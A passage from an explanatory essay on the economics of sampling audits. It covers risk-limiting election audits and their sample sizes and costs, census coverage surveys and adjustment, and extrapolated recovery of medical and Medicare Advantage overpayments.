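The figure of 4.8 comes almost entirely from the detection formula. One misread ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes. If the announced winner really lost, the machine must therefore have misread at least a share m/2 of the ballots. A sample of n misses them all with probability (1 − m/2)^n, and setting this equal to α gives roughly

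n = 2 × ln(1/α) / m

At a 10% risk limit, the sample is 4.6/m ballots, where m is the margin of victory as a share of ballots cast. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires about 4% more, or 4.8/m, because it lets auditors continue after finding a discrepancy. Under their rule, the sample rises to about 6.2/m at a 5% limit and 7.3/m at a 3% limit.

Ballot polling needs far more ballots because a single one reveals much less. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1 + m for each vote for the winner and by 1 − m for each vote for the other candidate, where m is now the gap as a share of valid votes. They stop when the score reaches 1/α, which is 10 at a 10% limit. If the announced shares are right, the logarithm of the score rises by about m²/2 per ballot, so the average sample is about

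n = 2 × ln(1/α) / m²

Halving the margin doubles the sample for comparison and quadruples it for polling.

For winners with 60% and 55% of the vote, this formula gives 115 and 460 ballots, close to the 120 and 480 that Lindeman and Stark expect. For a winner with 52%, it gives 2,880, while they expect 3,860. The difference is mostly because they assume a share one percentage point below the announced one, so that a small error in the first count is unlikely to force an unnecessary full count. At 52%, this assumption halves the winner's lead over an even split.

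These are averages, and according to the online calculator *rlacalc*, the actual size of a polling sample can vary tenfold or more. A comparison audit is easier to plan. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) describes the workload of such an audit as completely predictable from the margin if the machines counted correctly.

A 2012 white paper by a working group on these audits gives an example with 64,000 ballots in batches of 500, a margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%. It puts the sample at 80 ballots for a comparison audit, 700 for a polling audit and 13,000 for an audit that compares whole batches. For the same example, the comparison formula gives 60 ballots if all of them match and 78 to allow for one overstatement of one vote, and the polling formula gives 720.

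The 13,000 ballots make up 26 of the 128 batches, with 500 ballots in each. If the reported count gives the winner 54% of the vote in every batch, a batch can overstate the lead by at most 540 votes, which happens when all 500 ballots were really for the loser. The reported lead is 5,120 votes, so ten such batches could make the reported result wrong. A sample of 26 batches is the smallest with a 90% chance of including at least one of those ten.

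Early audits had to check ballots in batches because the voting systems of the time could not report how they had read each ballot. In 2008, Santa Cruz County audited a race with an 8% margin at a loose risk limit of 25%. Hall and colleagues report that staff counted 7,105 of the 26,655 ballots, which cost $3,248. Checking about 36 ballots would have been enough if the county had had a record of how the system read each one.

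### Where a full count becomes cheaper

Finding one particular sheet in a storeroom takes longer than counting the next sheet in a pile. Let k be the cost of a sampled ballot divided by the cost of a ballot in a full count. At a 10% limit, the two methods cost the same when k × n = N, which gives these break-even margins:

m = 4.8 × k / N for comparison

m = √(4.6 × k / N) for polling

If k is 5 and there are 64,000 ballots, the break-even margin is about 0.04% for comparison and 1.9% for polling.

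| Margin | Comparison sample | Cost relative to full count | Average polling sample | Cost relative to full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 0.2% | 115 | 0.9% |
| 8% | 60 | 0.5% | 720 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 240 | 1.9% | 11,500 | 90% |
| 1% | 480 | 3.8% | 46,100 | 360% |
| 0.1% | 4,800 | 38% | Over 4 million | Over 30,000% |

The calculated sample size for a ballot-polling audit can exceed the number of ballots because the formula allows for drawing the same ballot more than once. In practice, auditors would then count every ballot.

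If every sampled ballot matches, the break-even lead is 24 votes whatever the size of the electorate, since N cancels out once the margin is in votes. That assumption is too optimistic. Lindeman and Stark suggest planning for one overstatement and one understatement, each of one vote, per thousand ballots sampled. The understatement offsets only 60% of the overstatement, so each further thousand ballots sampled adds a little to the sample required. At that error rate, the break-even margin for 64,000 ballots rises to about 0.09%. Below about 0.06%, the typical audit never reaches the required sample size, even in a large state, and ends in a full count.

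The ratio of five is a guess based on thin evidence. Klotz sent the state an estimate for auditing 5,368 ballots in Douglas County. With 12 election judges, the audit would take 1,583 hours, including preparation, and cost $22,465, or almost 18 minutes and $4.19 per ballot. With 32 judges, it would take 1,187 hours and cost $17,137. The estimate came from an office that wanted the state to drop the idea. The $4.19 is about six times what Wisconsin paid per ballot in 2016, and 8 to 12 times the 35 to 51 cents per ballot that counting whole batches cost in three of the California audits of 2008.

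Copswiki's *Election Audit Strategy and BRAWL*, by a critic of these audits, reports that a 2019 pilot in Rhode Island suggested that polling takes 20% more time and comparison 25% more. If that is relative to counting the same number of ballots in a pile, k is only about 1.25. As k rises from 1.25 to 12, the break-even margin for 64,000 ballots rises from 0.01% to 0.09% for comparison and from 0.9% to 2.9% for polling, so the choice of method affects the margin much more than the exact value of k does.

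### How strict a limit is worth paying for

The rule for when to stop sampling also gives the best risk limit. The share of bad ballots is at least m/2 if the winner is wrong, and α is the chance that a clean sample has missed them all. The next ballot is worth checking as long as π × L × α × m/2 is more than c, so the best limit is about

α = 2 × c / (π × L × m)

Suppose a sampled ballot costs $4, the margin is 1%, and seating the right winner is worth $1 billion. If the chance of a wrong winner is one in 10,000, the best risk limit is 0.8%, which requires a sample of about 1,000 ballots and costs $4,000. If the chance is one in a million, it is still worth checking about 46 ballots. The $2 million recount was worthwhile only if the chance was at least one in 500, so a sample can be worthwhile on a suspicion far too weak to justify a recount.

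Comparison audits have a large fixed cost because officials need scanners that keep a record of each ballot, and they must store the paper in an order that lets them find the sheet matching each record. If they already scan ballots this way for other reasons, the extra fixed cost is small.

### Colorado's results

In 2017, Colorado became the first state to run comparison audits statewide. Most of its ballots arrive by mail and go through central scanners, so staff can keep them in sequence.

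The November 2022 audit had a 3% risk limit for selected contests. McBurnett (2023), in *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits*, reports that officials drew 6,454 of 3,526,411 ballot cards (some counties' ballots take up more than one card). Douglas County alone had expected to check almost that many for a single contest. The auditors read every contest on each card, an average of 36, and compared 233,223 votes in total. Most counties finished in a day. McBurnett, who helped write the audit software, gives no costs. At Douglas County's $4.19 per card, checking the sample would have cost about $27,000, compared with $1.7 million for counting all 2.5 million ballots by hand at Wisconsin's 67 cents per ballot.

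There were 186 discrepancies, or 0.08% of the votes compared. McBurnett's provisional breakdown attributes 116 to auditors who pulled the wrong ballot and 44 to other mistakes by the audit boards. Another 16 came from adjudication, in which election workers decide how to count marks that the scanner flagged as unclear. Six came from limitations of the voting system, three from voters' mistakes, and one from a ballot on which the voter's intent was unclear. At least 86% of the discrepancies were therefore errors in the audit. The remaining 26 amount to about one in every 9,000 votes compared.

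Such false alarms can be expensive. If a wrongly pulled ballot shows a vote for the loser where the record has one for the winner, it counts as a two-vote overstatement. This adds 7/m ballots to the sample, more than a clean audit needs in total. At a margin of 1%, that is 700 ballots, or nearly $3,000 at Douglas County's price per ballot. Auditors should check that they have the right sheet before they record a discrepancy.

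Even a minor discrepancy can bring the whole team back another day to check a few more ballots, so McBurnett recommends drawing a few extra at the start. Raising the first sample from 4.8/m to 6.2/m ballots, where m is the margin, is enough to finish the audit despite a single one-vote overstatement. At a margin of 5%, this adds 28 ballots and about $120.

### Georgia and North Carolina

Georgia's 2020 presidential election was too close to audit easily by sampling. Biden led by just under 0.3% among about five million ballots, and officials could not match the machines' records to individual sheets. A polling audit at a 10% limit would have needed well over half a million ballots on average. If each sampled ballot had cost five times as much to check as a ballot in a full count, the sample would still have been somewhat cheaper. But it could easily have been several times larger than the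 average, and the state had only days before certification.

The counties counted every ballot by hand instead, in less than a week. Biden remained ahead by about 12,000 votes. The count also found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their first totals. A sample would not reliably have found these, because a manifest based on those totals may omit the same ballots. Officials have to find such ballots by comparing the number of ballots in storage with the number of people who voted.

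North Carolina used a sample to decide whether to recount every ballot by hand. In the 2024 election for a seat on the state's Supreme Court, Allison Riggs led Jefferson Griffin by 734 votes out of about 5.5 million after a machine recount. Griffin then requested a hand recount, which under state law begins with all the ballots from a random 3% of precincts in each county. A full hand count follows only if the changes in the sample, extrapolated to the whole state, would reverse the result. The extrapolated changes would not have reversed it, so there was no full hand count and Riggs kept her lead.

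With 3% of the ballots sampled, a net shift of about 22 votes towards Griffin would have triggered a full count. This rule uses the evidence sensibly, but it does not keep the risk of confirming the wrong winner low. If a full count would have put Griffin ahead by a single vote, the sample would have failed to trigger one about half the time. North Carolina's rule requires a full count only if the sample shows that the declared winner probably lost, whereas a risk-limiting audit leads to one unless the sample shows that she probably won.

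Georgia now audits statewide contests by comparing whole batches. In 2022, its counties counted more than 231,000 cards, according to Stark (2023), although the method should have needed only about 103,000. He calculates that about 1,300 would have been enough with his newer method, ONEAudit. ONEAudit gives each ballot in a batch an artificial record equal to the batch's average, so auditors can draw single ballots even when the machines report only batch totals. Counting 231,000 cards would cost about $106,000 at the 46 cents per ballot that Santa Cruz paid, while 1,300 would cost about $5,400 at Douglas County's price.

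### Fixed percentages

Many states instead count a fixed share of precincts or machines, often between 1% and 5%. This method is easy to explain and to budget for, whereas Maryland's election board worried that counties could not plan staffing for an audit whose size depends on the margin. It can also be very cheap. *Principles and Best Practices for Post-Election Audits* puts the wages for Minnesota's 2006 audit at no more than $27,000, or 9 to 10 cents per hand-counted vote.

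But a fixed share of ballots has little to do with how much evidence a contest needs. *Best Practices*, a guide to these audits, notes that auditing a fixed share often means counting more or fewer ballots than necessary. If ballots are drawn one by one and compared with machine records, a contest with a 20% margin needs a sample of 24, but a 1% sample of five million ballots would be 50,000. A contest with a 1% margin needs 480, but in a town with 10,000 ballots, a 1% sample would be only 100.

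Hall and colleagues thought the lack of a sound rule for expanding an audit was a more serious fault than the size of the sample. In 2009, most state laws didn't provide for expanding an audit, even if it uncovered large errors. Tennessee's law required officials to count another 3% of precincts if the first 3% were wrong by more than 1%, and after that allowed but did not require them to count more. An official with a fixed budget can fix much of this by publishing the risk that the sample achieved and setting in advance the risk level at which a full count begins.

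### Paper that nobody can trust

A risk-limiting audit shows only whether the count matches the paper ballots. If somebody has replaced the ballots, a perfect sample will confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater." The white paper, quoted in CTVotersCount's *Risk Limiting Audits*, makes the same point about recounts: "Auditing or recounting an untrustworthy audit trail yields untrustworthy results."

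The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a full hand count, so it is not a reason to prefer a full count to a sample. Spending money on seals, cameras and custody records can therefore be more worthwhile than spending it on checking more ballots.

A ballot can also be printed with the wrong votes. In Georgia, most people who vote in person use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and they do not always read the printout. McBurnett warns against relying on such machines. A hand count of the printouts shows what the machines printed, but it can confirm what voters chose only if enough of them checked their printouts.

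### Contests that nobody audits

An audit of one contest does not limit the risk in the others. Colorado's 2022 audit produced data on 981 contests but was designed to meet the risk limit in only 68, and McBurnett considers some of those artificial. In the 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate, 16 counties each audited their own county's margin. Joe O'Dea won statewide, but Ron Hanks led in some of these counties. The audits there would have escalated if O'Dea had gained votes, even though those gains would have made his statewide win more secure.

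Ballots drawn to audit one contest also give some evidence about the other contests on them, with little extra work. The 2023 race for mayor of Arvada had a margin of about 1%. In Jefferson County, which accounted for 98.4% of the contest, auditors checked 46 ballots that included the race, and all of them matched. McBurnett puts the risk at about 80%, and the comparison formula gives the same figure. This is weak evidence, since meeting a 3% risk limit would have taken about 730 ballots.

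Auditing a small contest takes a lot of work partly because officials draw the sample from all of a county's cards. If only a tenth of the cards include the race, about nine in ten sampled cards are no use for checking it. Boulder County solved this in 2023 by sampling only from cards that contained its mayoral contest.

Requiring a strict limit for every contest can backfire. California's rules for 2019 to 2021 made any office that chose a risk-limiting audit apply it to all contests, and no office chose one. McBurnett would rather officials audited a close race at a 50% limit than a landslide at 3%. At a margin of 1%, a 50% limit takes about 144 ballots, or $600 at Douglas County's price. A landslide with a 30% margin needs only about 24 ballots for a 3% limit, but ordinary counting errors almost certainly did not change its winner.

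## Checking a census by counting a sample of areas again

A census is a claim about how many people live in each place. The census office can check it by sending interviewers back to homes in a random sample of areas. Statisticians call this a coverage survey or post-enumeration survey. Election officials recounting votes have all the ballots in storage, but a census office has no list of everyone it should have counted, so it must also estimate how many people both the census and the survey missed.

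### Estimating a population from two incomplete lists

Suppose the census lists 80 real residents of a block. Later, interviewers who have not seen that list find 75 people who lived there on census day. Clerks compare the two lists and find 60 people on both. The census therefore reached 60 of the 75 people in the second count, or 80%. If it reached the same share of everybody, its 80 residents are 80% of the population, which must be

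80 × 75 / 60 = 100

The general rule is the first count times the second count, divided by the number of people in both.

| | In the second count | Not in the second count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the census | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not in the census | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Both counts missed the five people in the "neither" cell. The formula estimates their number from the other three cells. According to the Census Bureau's *Post-Enumeration Surveys*, the United States has used this method, called dual-system estimation, since 1980.

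Census lists also contain duplicates and people who should not be there, such as babies born after census day. The office checks a sample of census records from the same areas to estimate how many are wrong, and it leaves those out of the formula. If the block's list had 88 entries and eight were wrong, the census missed 20 people and wrongly included eight, a net undercount of 12. If the list had the same 80 correct entries but 20 wrong ones, the total would have been right.

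The estimate depends on accurate matching. If the clerks overlook three of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 105. It also assumes that people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missed by the survey. If ten more people on the block avoid both counts, the estimate stays at 100 although 110 people live there.

This assumption probably fails for young children. The 2020 survey put the undercount of children under five at 2.79%, while an estimate based mainly on birth records put it at 5.4%. The bureau trusts the birth records more. Parents who leave a baby off the census form may well leave it out of the survey interview too.

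### What the 2020 survey found

The US Census Bureau audits its own count. For 2020, it sampled 161,000 homes in 10,000 blocks, or roughly one in 860 US homes, and completed 114,000 interviews, according to its *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022).

The Census Bureau (2022) estimated that the census had undercounted the population by 782,000 people, or 0.24%. The standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, was 0.25%, so the national total may have been exactly right.

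That figure is the net result of much larger errors. The bureau estimated 18.8 million omissions, offset by about 7.2 million erroneous records, mostly duplicates, and 10.9 million imputed ones, which the bureau filled in statistically because it knew almost nothing about the people concerned. Some imputed records stand for real residents. If a neighbour correctly reports that three people live next door but gives no names, the total is right, but the survey records three omissions and three imputations. Even if every imputed record stood for a real person, the census would still have missed about 8 million people and wrongly included 7.2 million records.

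The 2010 census had an even smaller net error, an overcount of 36,000. The Census Bureau's *2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Overview* lists 16.0 million omissions in that census, which were almost entirely offset by 10.0 million erroneous records and 6.0 million imputations.

Errors that cancel out nationally do not cancel out for each group within the country. In the table, a minus sign means an undercount.

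| Group | Net error, 2010 | Net error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Children under five | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |

The bureau also found undercounts in six states, from 1.92% in Texas to 5.04% in Arkansas, and overcounts in eight, from 1.49% in Ohio to 6.79% in Hawaii. It tested the 50 states and Washington, DC, at 90% confidence, so about five would have looked wrong by chance even if every count had been perfect.

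When a fixed number of seats or dollars is being shared out, differences in the undercount between groups and places matter more than the error in the national total. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that a census with nearly the right total can be less fair than one that misses 1% or 2% of every group everywhere. A uniform undercount would leave each state's share unchanged.

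### What the survey costs

The best cost figures come from the 2000 census. According to *2000 Census* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the bureau first planned to survey 750,000 homes for about $400 million. It later cut the sample to 300,000 homes and the budget by about $214 million, or $476 for each home dropped. If every home cost that much, about $43 million of the remaining budget was fixed cost. Both estimates are rough because the bureau had not tracked all of the programme's costs.

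The bureau's announcements of the 2020 results do not give the cost of that survey. At the 2000 prices, surveying 161,000 homes would cost about $120 million. The whole census cost $13.7 billion, according to GAO's *2020 Census* (2023). Surveying every home this way would cost about $66 billion, nearly five times as much as the census. The bureau therefore cannot afford a full check, which election auditors can fall back on when a sample is inconclusive.

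### Two rules for using the result

In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics extrapolated from its 2021 coverage survey to adjust the published population estimates, so the official figures account for people the census missed.

In the United States, the survey cannot change the census counts used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Supreme Court ruled in January 1999 that the Census Act prohibits using sampling to produce those counts. Two lower-court panels had already read the act that way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sampling for Census 2000*.

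The ruling left the bureau free to use sampling for other purposes, such as distributing federal money. But the bureau's acting director decided twice in 2001 not to adjust the 2000 figures for any purpose, because of errors and uncertainties in the survey.

American surveys mainly help the bureau plan the next census. GAO's *2020 Census* (2024) counts more than 50 research projects and related efforts for 2030, some of which respond to the errors found in 2020. The bureau also now uses the age and sex results of its birth-record analysis in its annual population estimates, and has studied whether the survey could inform them too. Many funding programmes use those estimates, so measuring coverage can eventually change how some money is distributed, even though the census counts stay the same.

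### What an accurate count is worth

*Balancing 2020 Census Cost and Accuracy* (Seeskin and Spencer, 2018) estimated how errors in state populations would distort the division of House seats and federal funds. Seeskin and Spencer simulated true populations and census errors 5,000 times, divided the seats using each set of figures, and compared the results. They measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error across the states, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

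In *Effects of Census Accuracy on Apportionment of Congress*, Seeskin and Spencer (2015) expected between 1.3 and 1.9 misallocated seats at an average census error of 0.5%, depending on how the errors were related. They expected 4.7 to 7.0 at an average error of 2%, and 9.3 to 14.0 at 4%. Each seat that moves from one state to another counts twice in these totals, once for the state that loses it and once for the state that gains it.

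They also projected which states would be affected in 2020. If the errors matched those measured in 2010, which averaged 0.59%, Texas would lose a seat to Minnesota. If the errors followed the same pattern but averaged 0.71%, Florida would also lose a seat to Ohio. At 1.67%, Texas would lose a second seat, to Rhode Island.

The expected misallocation of funds over ten years was $40 billion to $50 billion at an average error of 2%, and about $80 billion at 4%. These estimates are based on 18 programmes, weighted to represent all those that use census data, and on the assumption that the same programmes continue with the same funding for a decade.

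GAO calls the effect of census errors on federal funding minor because, in its own simulations, programme money shifted between states by only a fraction of a percent. This is compatible with the finding of $45 billion over ten years. The programmes paid out more than $675 billion in 2015, and at that rate $45 billion is about 0.7% of ten years' payments.

The loss to the country is smaller than the amount misallocated, because other states gain most of what one state loses. Seeskin and Spencer leave the value of preventing misallocation as a political question, but their figures give a break-even point. Congress set a target of $12.5 billion for the 2020 census, about $5 billion (almost 30%) less than repeating the 2010 methods would have cost. If the cheaper methods had added one percentage point to the average state error, they would have misallocated another $18 billion to $26 billion.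 The saving would then have been worthwhile only if preventing a dollar of misallocation was worth less than about 19 to 28 cents.

### The return on the same sample under each rule

Each percentage point of average state error leads to about $20 billion of misallocation over the decade. If the country would pay 5 cents to prevent each dollar of misallocation, it would pay about $1 billion to prevent each point of error.

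An adjusted count has errors too. Ranges for nine states in the Census Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) imply an average sampling error of about 1.4%. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many homes. If the office replaces the census figures with the survey's estimates, the loss plus the cost of surveying n homes is

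$1 billion × 1.4 × √(161,000/n) + $43 million + $476 × n

This is lowest with a sample of about 700,000 homes. If preventing a dollar of misallocation is worth only 1 cent, the best sample size falls to about 240,000 homes.

| Average state error in the census | Loss with no survey | Loss and survey cost, adjusting with 161,000 homes | Loss and survey cost, adjusting with 700,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
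| 0.6% | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2% | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 4% | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

Adjusting the census helps when the census is less accurate than the survey. If the average state error is 2%, adjusting with a survey of 161,000 homes saves about $500 million, and with one of 700,000 homes about $1 billion. If the error is 0.6%, about what the bureau measured in 2010, adjusting with either survey makes the figures worse. Moving each state's count only part of the way towards the survey's estimate would limit the damage, but someone would have to decide how far to move it.

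Under the American rule, the 161,000-home survey costs $120 million and doesn't change this decade's seats. At $1 billion per percentage point, it breaks even if its lessons reduce the average state error in the next census by 0.12 points. A survey of 700,000 homes would have to reduce that error by 0.38 points. The extra homes would mainly make the error estimates more precise, but the bureau can't use those estimates to correct the apportionment count. The bureau's decision in 1999 to cut the planned sample by 60% after the Supreme Court's ruling fits this reasoning.

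### The case against adjustment

A survey that works for the whole country can be nearly useless for a county. The 2020 sample covered 10,000 blocks and averaged about 50 homes per county, but many counties had no blocks in it. The bureau published no county estimates because they would have required too many assumptions. To adjust a small town's count, for example, it would have to assume that the census missed the same share of renters there as elsewhere. The survey also excluded about 8 million people, most of them in places such as prisons, nursing homes and college dormitories.

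A larger sample would not fix errors in matching and interviewing. The 2000 survey exaggerated the net undercount, partly because of matching errors. In 2020, only 83.2% of occupied homes in the sample responded, down from 96.6% in 2010, and the interviews ended almost a year after census day. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025) found that the bureau's methods met statistical standards but that the missing data, small sample and late quality checks made the survey's validity questionable. The bureau disputed the conclusions, according to The Census Project's *Inspector General Questions Validity of 2020 Census Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025).

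Adjustment would also be politically contentious because very few people can decide a House seat. *Census Errors Will Distort Elections, Funding for Next Decade*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that Minnesota would have lost a seat with 26 fewer residents, while the survey estimated that the state was overcounted by 216,971. Rhode Island kept a seat by about 19,000 people and was overcounted by an estimated 55,000 or more. Texas fell 189,000 people short of another seat and was undercounted by an estimated 560,319.

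These comparisons are weaker than they look. The lower end of the survey's 90% range for Rhode Island is about 29,000 people, which still exceeds the state's margin. But the lower end for Texas is about 166,000, which would not have been enough for the extra seat. Each state's seats also depend on every other state's population, so a proper calculation would have to include the uncertainty in all 50 estimates.

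The choice of method can matter as much as the data. For 2010, the bureau estimated each state's error largely from national and regional error rates for different groups, and found no significant error in any state. Its officials later showed that the more direct method used in 2020 would have found significant errors in some states. If the bureau chose between such methods after seeing the results, it would also be choosing which states gained seats. Choosing the method before the survey begins would prevent this, but states that lost seats could still challenge its assumptions.

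## Medical payment claims and tax returns

Health insurers have more freedom to extrapolate than the US Census Bureau. After checking a sample of bills, they can demand repayment on thousands of others that nobody has checked. An audit can therefore be worth its cost even when repayments on the sample alone would not cover it.

In a medical audit, the claimant is a doctor's practice, hospital or other provider, and the unit is usually a bill that the insurer has already paid. A reviewer compares the bill with the patient's medical record. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) describes audits of California's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. A clinic may have sent a million bills in three years. The auditor allows each sampled bill in full, in part or not at all.

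Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older people. In 1986 HCFA, the agency that then ran it, ruled in *Use of Statistical Sampling to Project Overpayments to Providers and Suppliers* that overpayments may be estimated from a sample when a provider's bills are numerous and show a pattern of errors, and a case-by-case review is not feasible. Similarly, Texas tax auditors may sample a company's records when a full audit would cost too much for the benefit it brings, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Auditing Fundamentals* (2021). They still check purchases of assets one by one unless the purchases follow a regular pattern.

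### From a sample of bills to a demand for repayment

Suppose an insurer has paid a clinic for 10,000 bills of $200 each and should have refused one in ten. Overpayments average $20 per bill and total $200,000. Reviewing a bill costs $50, so if the insurer could take back only the overpayments it found, it would lose an average of $30 per review, and by the all-or-none rule it should check nothing. A random sample of 460 bills would cost $23,000 to review and reveal about $9,200 in overpayments.

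To extrapolate, the insurer multiplies the average overpayment in the sample by the number of bills. The result may be too high by chance, so the insurer subtracts an allowance and demands the lower end of the estimate:

N × (average overpayment in the sample − t × s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the overpayments, which measures how much they vary from bill to bill. It is $60 in this example, because nine bills in ten have no overpayment and the tenth has one of $200. Dividing s by √n gives the typical sampling error of the average. The confidence factor t depends on how cautious the insurer wants to be. A value of 1.645 gives about a 95% chance that the demand does not exceed the true total. With 460 sampled bills, the allowance is $4.60 per bill, so the insurer demands about $15.40 for each of the 10,000 bills, or $154,000.

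### The sample that recovers the most

A larger sample reduces the allowance but costs more. Hearing officers in Medicaid cases often based repayments on the lower end of an estimate, so Heiner and Whitby (1980), in *Maximizing Restitution for Erroneous Medical Payments When Auditing Samples*, proposed choosing the sample size that maximises net recovery. If y is the true average overpayment, the expected net recovery is

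N × (y − t × s / √n) − c × n − F

One more bill in the sample reduces the allowance by about t × s / (2 × n^(3/2)) on each of the N bills. The insurer should stop when this gain equals the cost of the review:

N × t × s / (2 × n^(3/2)) = c

n = (N × t × s / 2c)^(2/3)

In the example, n is 9,870^(2/3), or about 460 bills.

| Bills checked | Average demand | Cost of reviews | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
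| 30 | $20,000 | $1,500 | $18,000 |
| 100 | $101,000 | $5,000 | $96,000 |
| 460 | $154,000 | $23,000 | $131,000 |
| 1,000 | $169,000 | $50,000 | $119,000 |
| 2,000 | $178,000 | $100,000 | $78,000 |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | −$300,000 |

A full check has no sampling error to allow for, but it loses $300,000. Any sample of about 300 to 700 bills comes within roughly $3,000 of the maximum, so the insurer does not need to find the exact best size.

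At the best sample size, the allowance equals twice the cost of the reviews, so the net recovery is N × y − 3 × c × n − F. With no fixed cost, the clinic audit breaks even when about 2.1% of the bills are bad, compared with 25% without extrapolation.

The insurer has to estimate s before it has seen any overpayments. Norris notes that a trial sample is a nuisance for the provider, who has to pull records twice, and shows how to estimate the spread from the bills themselves. If each bill is either wholly right or wholly wrong, and a share p is wrong regardless of size, then s² is approximately

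p × (average squared bill) − (p × average bill)²

For the clinic, this is 0.1 × 40,000 − 20², or 3,600, and its square root is $60. When bills vary in size, sorting them into groups of similar amounts and sampling each group separately can reduce the sampling error. If grouping the bills had the same effect as halving s, the best sample would fall to 290 bills and the net recovery would rise to about $156,500.

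An insurer with a fixed budget for auditing many providers has to divide its reviews among them. *Maximizing Restitution for Erroneous Medical Payments When Auditing Samples from More Than One Provider* (1983) compares several ways to do this. If reviews cost the same everywhere and the insurer uses the same confidence factor for every provider, the formula implies that each sample should be proportional to (N × s)^(2/3), where N is the provider's number of bills and s is the spread. A provider with eight times as many bills and the same spread should get a sample four times as large.

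### Who bears the risk of a wrong estimate

If the insurer could demand the middle of the estimated range, it would recover $200,000 on average whatever the sample size, so it would have no financial reason to check more than a few bills. The clinic would bear the risk of a badly wrong estimate. Demanding the lower end instead gives the insurer a reason to pay for a more precise estimate.

This protection is weaker when overpayments are rare or vary widely in size. The formula assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, and in these cases the lower end can exceed the true total more often than the stated confidence level allows. At the clinic's break-even rate of 2.1%, the best sample would contain only about six bad bills, so the insurer should not rely on the simple formula.

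Extrapolation also multiplies the reviewer's mistakes. Wrongly disallowing one $200 bill in a sample of 460 adds about $4,300 to the demand. Without extrapolation, the mistake would cost the clinic $200, which might not be worth an appeal. The insurer can therefore justify spending much more on a second review of each disallowed bill than on the first.

### Medicare Advantage

The biggest dispute over extrapolation concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare members. It pays more for members with more serious diagnoses, so an insurer gains by reporting illnesses its members do not have. The federal government estimates that unsupported diagnoses lead to roughly $17 billion in overpayments a year, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from a trade association for care homes.

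CMS, the agency that now runs Medicare, checks these diagnoses in Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. The claimant is the insurer, and the sampling unit is a member. Reviewers compare each sampled member's reported diagnoses with medical records. Each audit covers one contract for one payment year. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts for every payment year. The audits for 2019 cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. In a January memo, CMS (2026) set the samples at 35 to 200 members and said it planned to start new audits about every three months.

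Medicare Advantage has about 35 million members, so $17 billion is just under $500 per member. If CMS could recover only what it found in random samples, reviewing a member's records would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. Even if it sampled 200 members from each of 550 contracts, it would recover only a little over $50 million for each payment year.

EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS expects to collect an average of about $9 billion per payment year with extrapolation. That is more than $80,000 for each member reviewed, so these audits would pay for themselves at almost any plausible cost per review. CMS's 2023 estimates, as reported by National Law Review, were much lower but showed a similar gap between collections with extrapolation ($479.4 million a year) and without it (about $8.2 million).

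The government's health inspector general runs separate audits of diagnoses with a high risk of error. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes one that covered a Humana contract in Louisiana for 2017 and 2018. The auditors found more than $550,000 in overpayments in the sample and estimated more than $10 million for all such diagnoses under the contract. They recommended recovering only about half of that estimate, because CMS's rule did not allow extrapolation for years before 2018. Pifer Parduhn's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026) reports that two later audits, of Humana and UnitedHealthcare plans, put overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

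The CMS rule *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) provided for extrapolation from payment year 2018 and rejected the fee-for-service adjuster, a deduction that insurers wanted. CMS bases its payment rates on records from traditional Medicare, which contain unsupported diagnoses too. Insurers argue that CMS should allow for those errors before it asks for money back.

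Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds. According to Groom Law Group, CMS had justified dropping the adjuster with one set of reasons in its proposal and another in the final rule, so insurers had no chance to comment on the final reasons. The court did not find extrapolation statistically unsound. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that CMS now had to consider whether auditing every contract was worthwhile without extrapolation.

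CMS appealed in November 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025). At a hearing on 5 October 2026, the appeal judges seemed reluctant to accept that CMS had followed the proper steps, as Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*.

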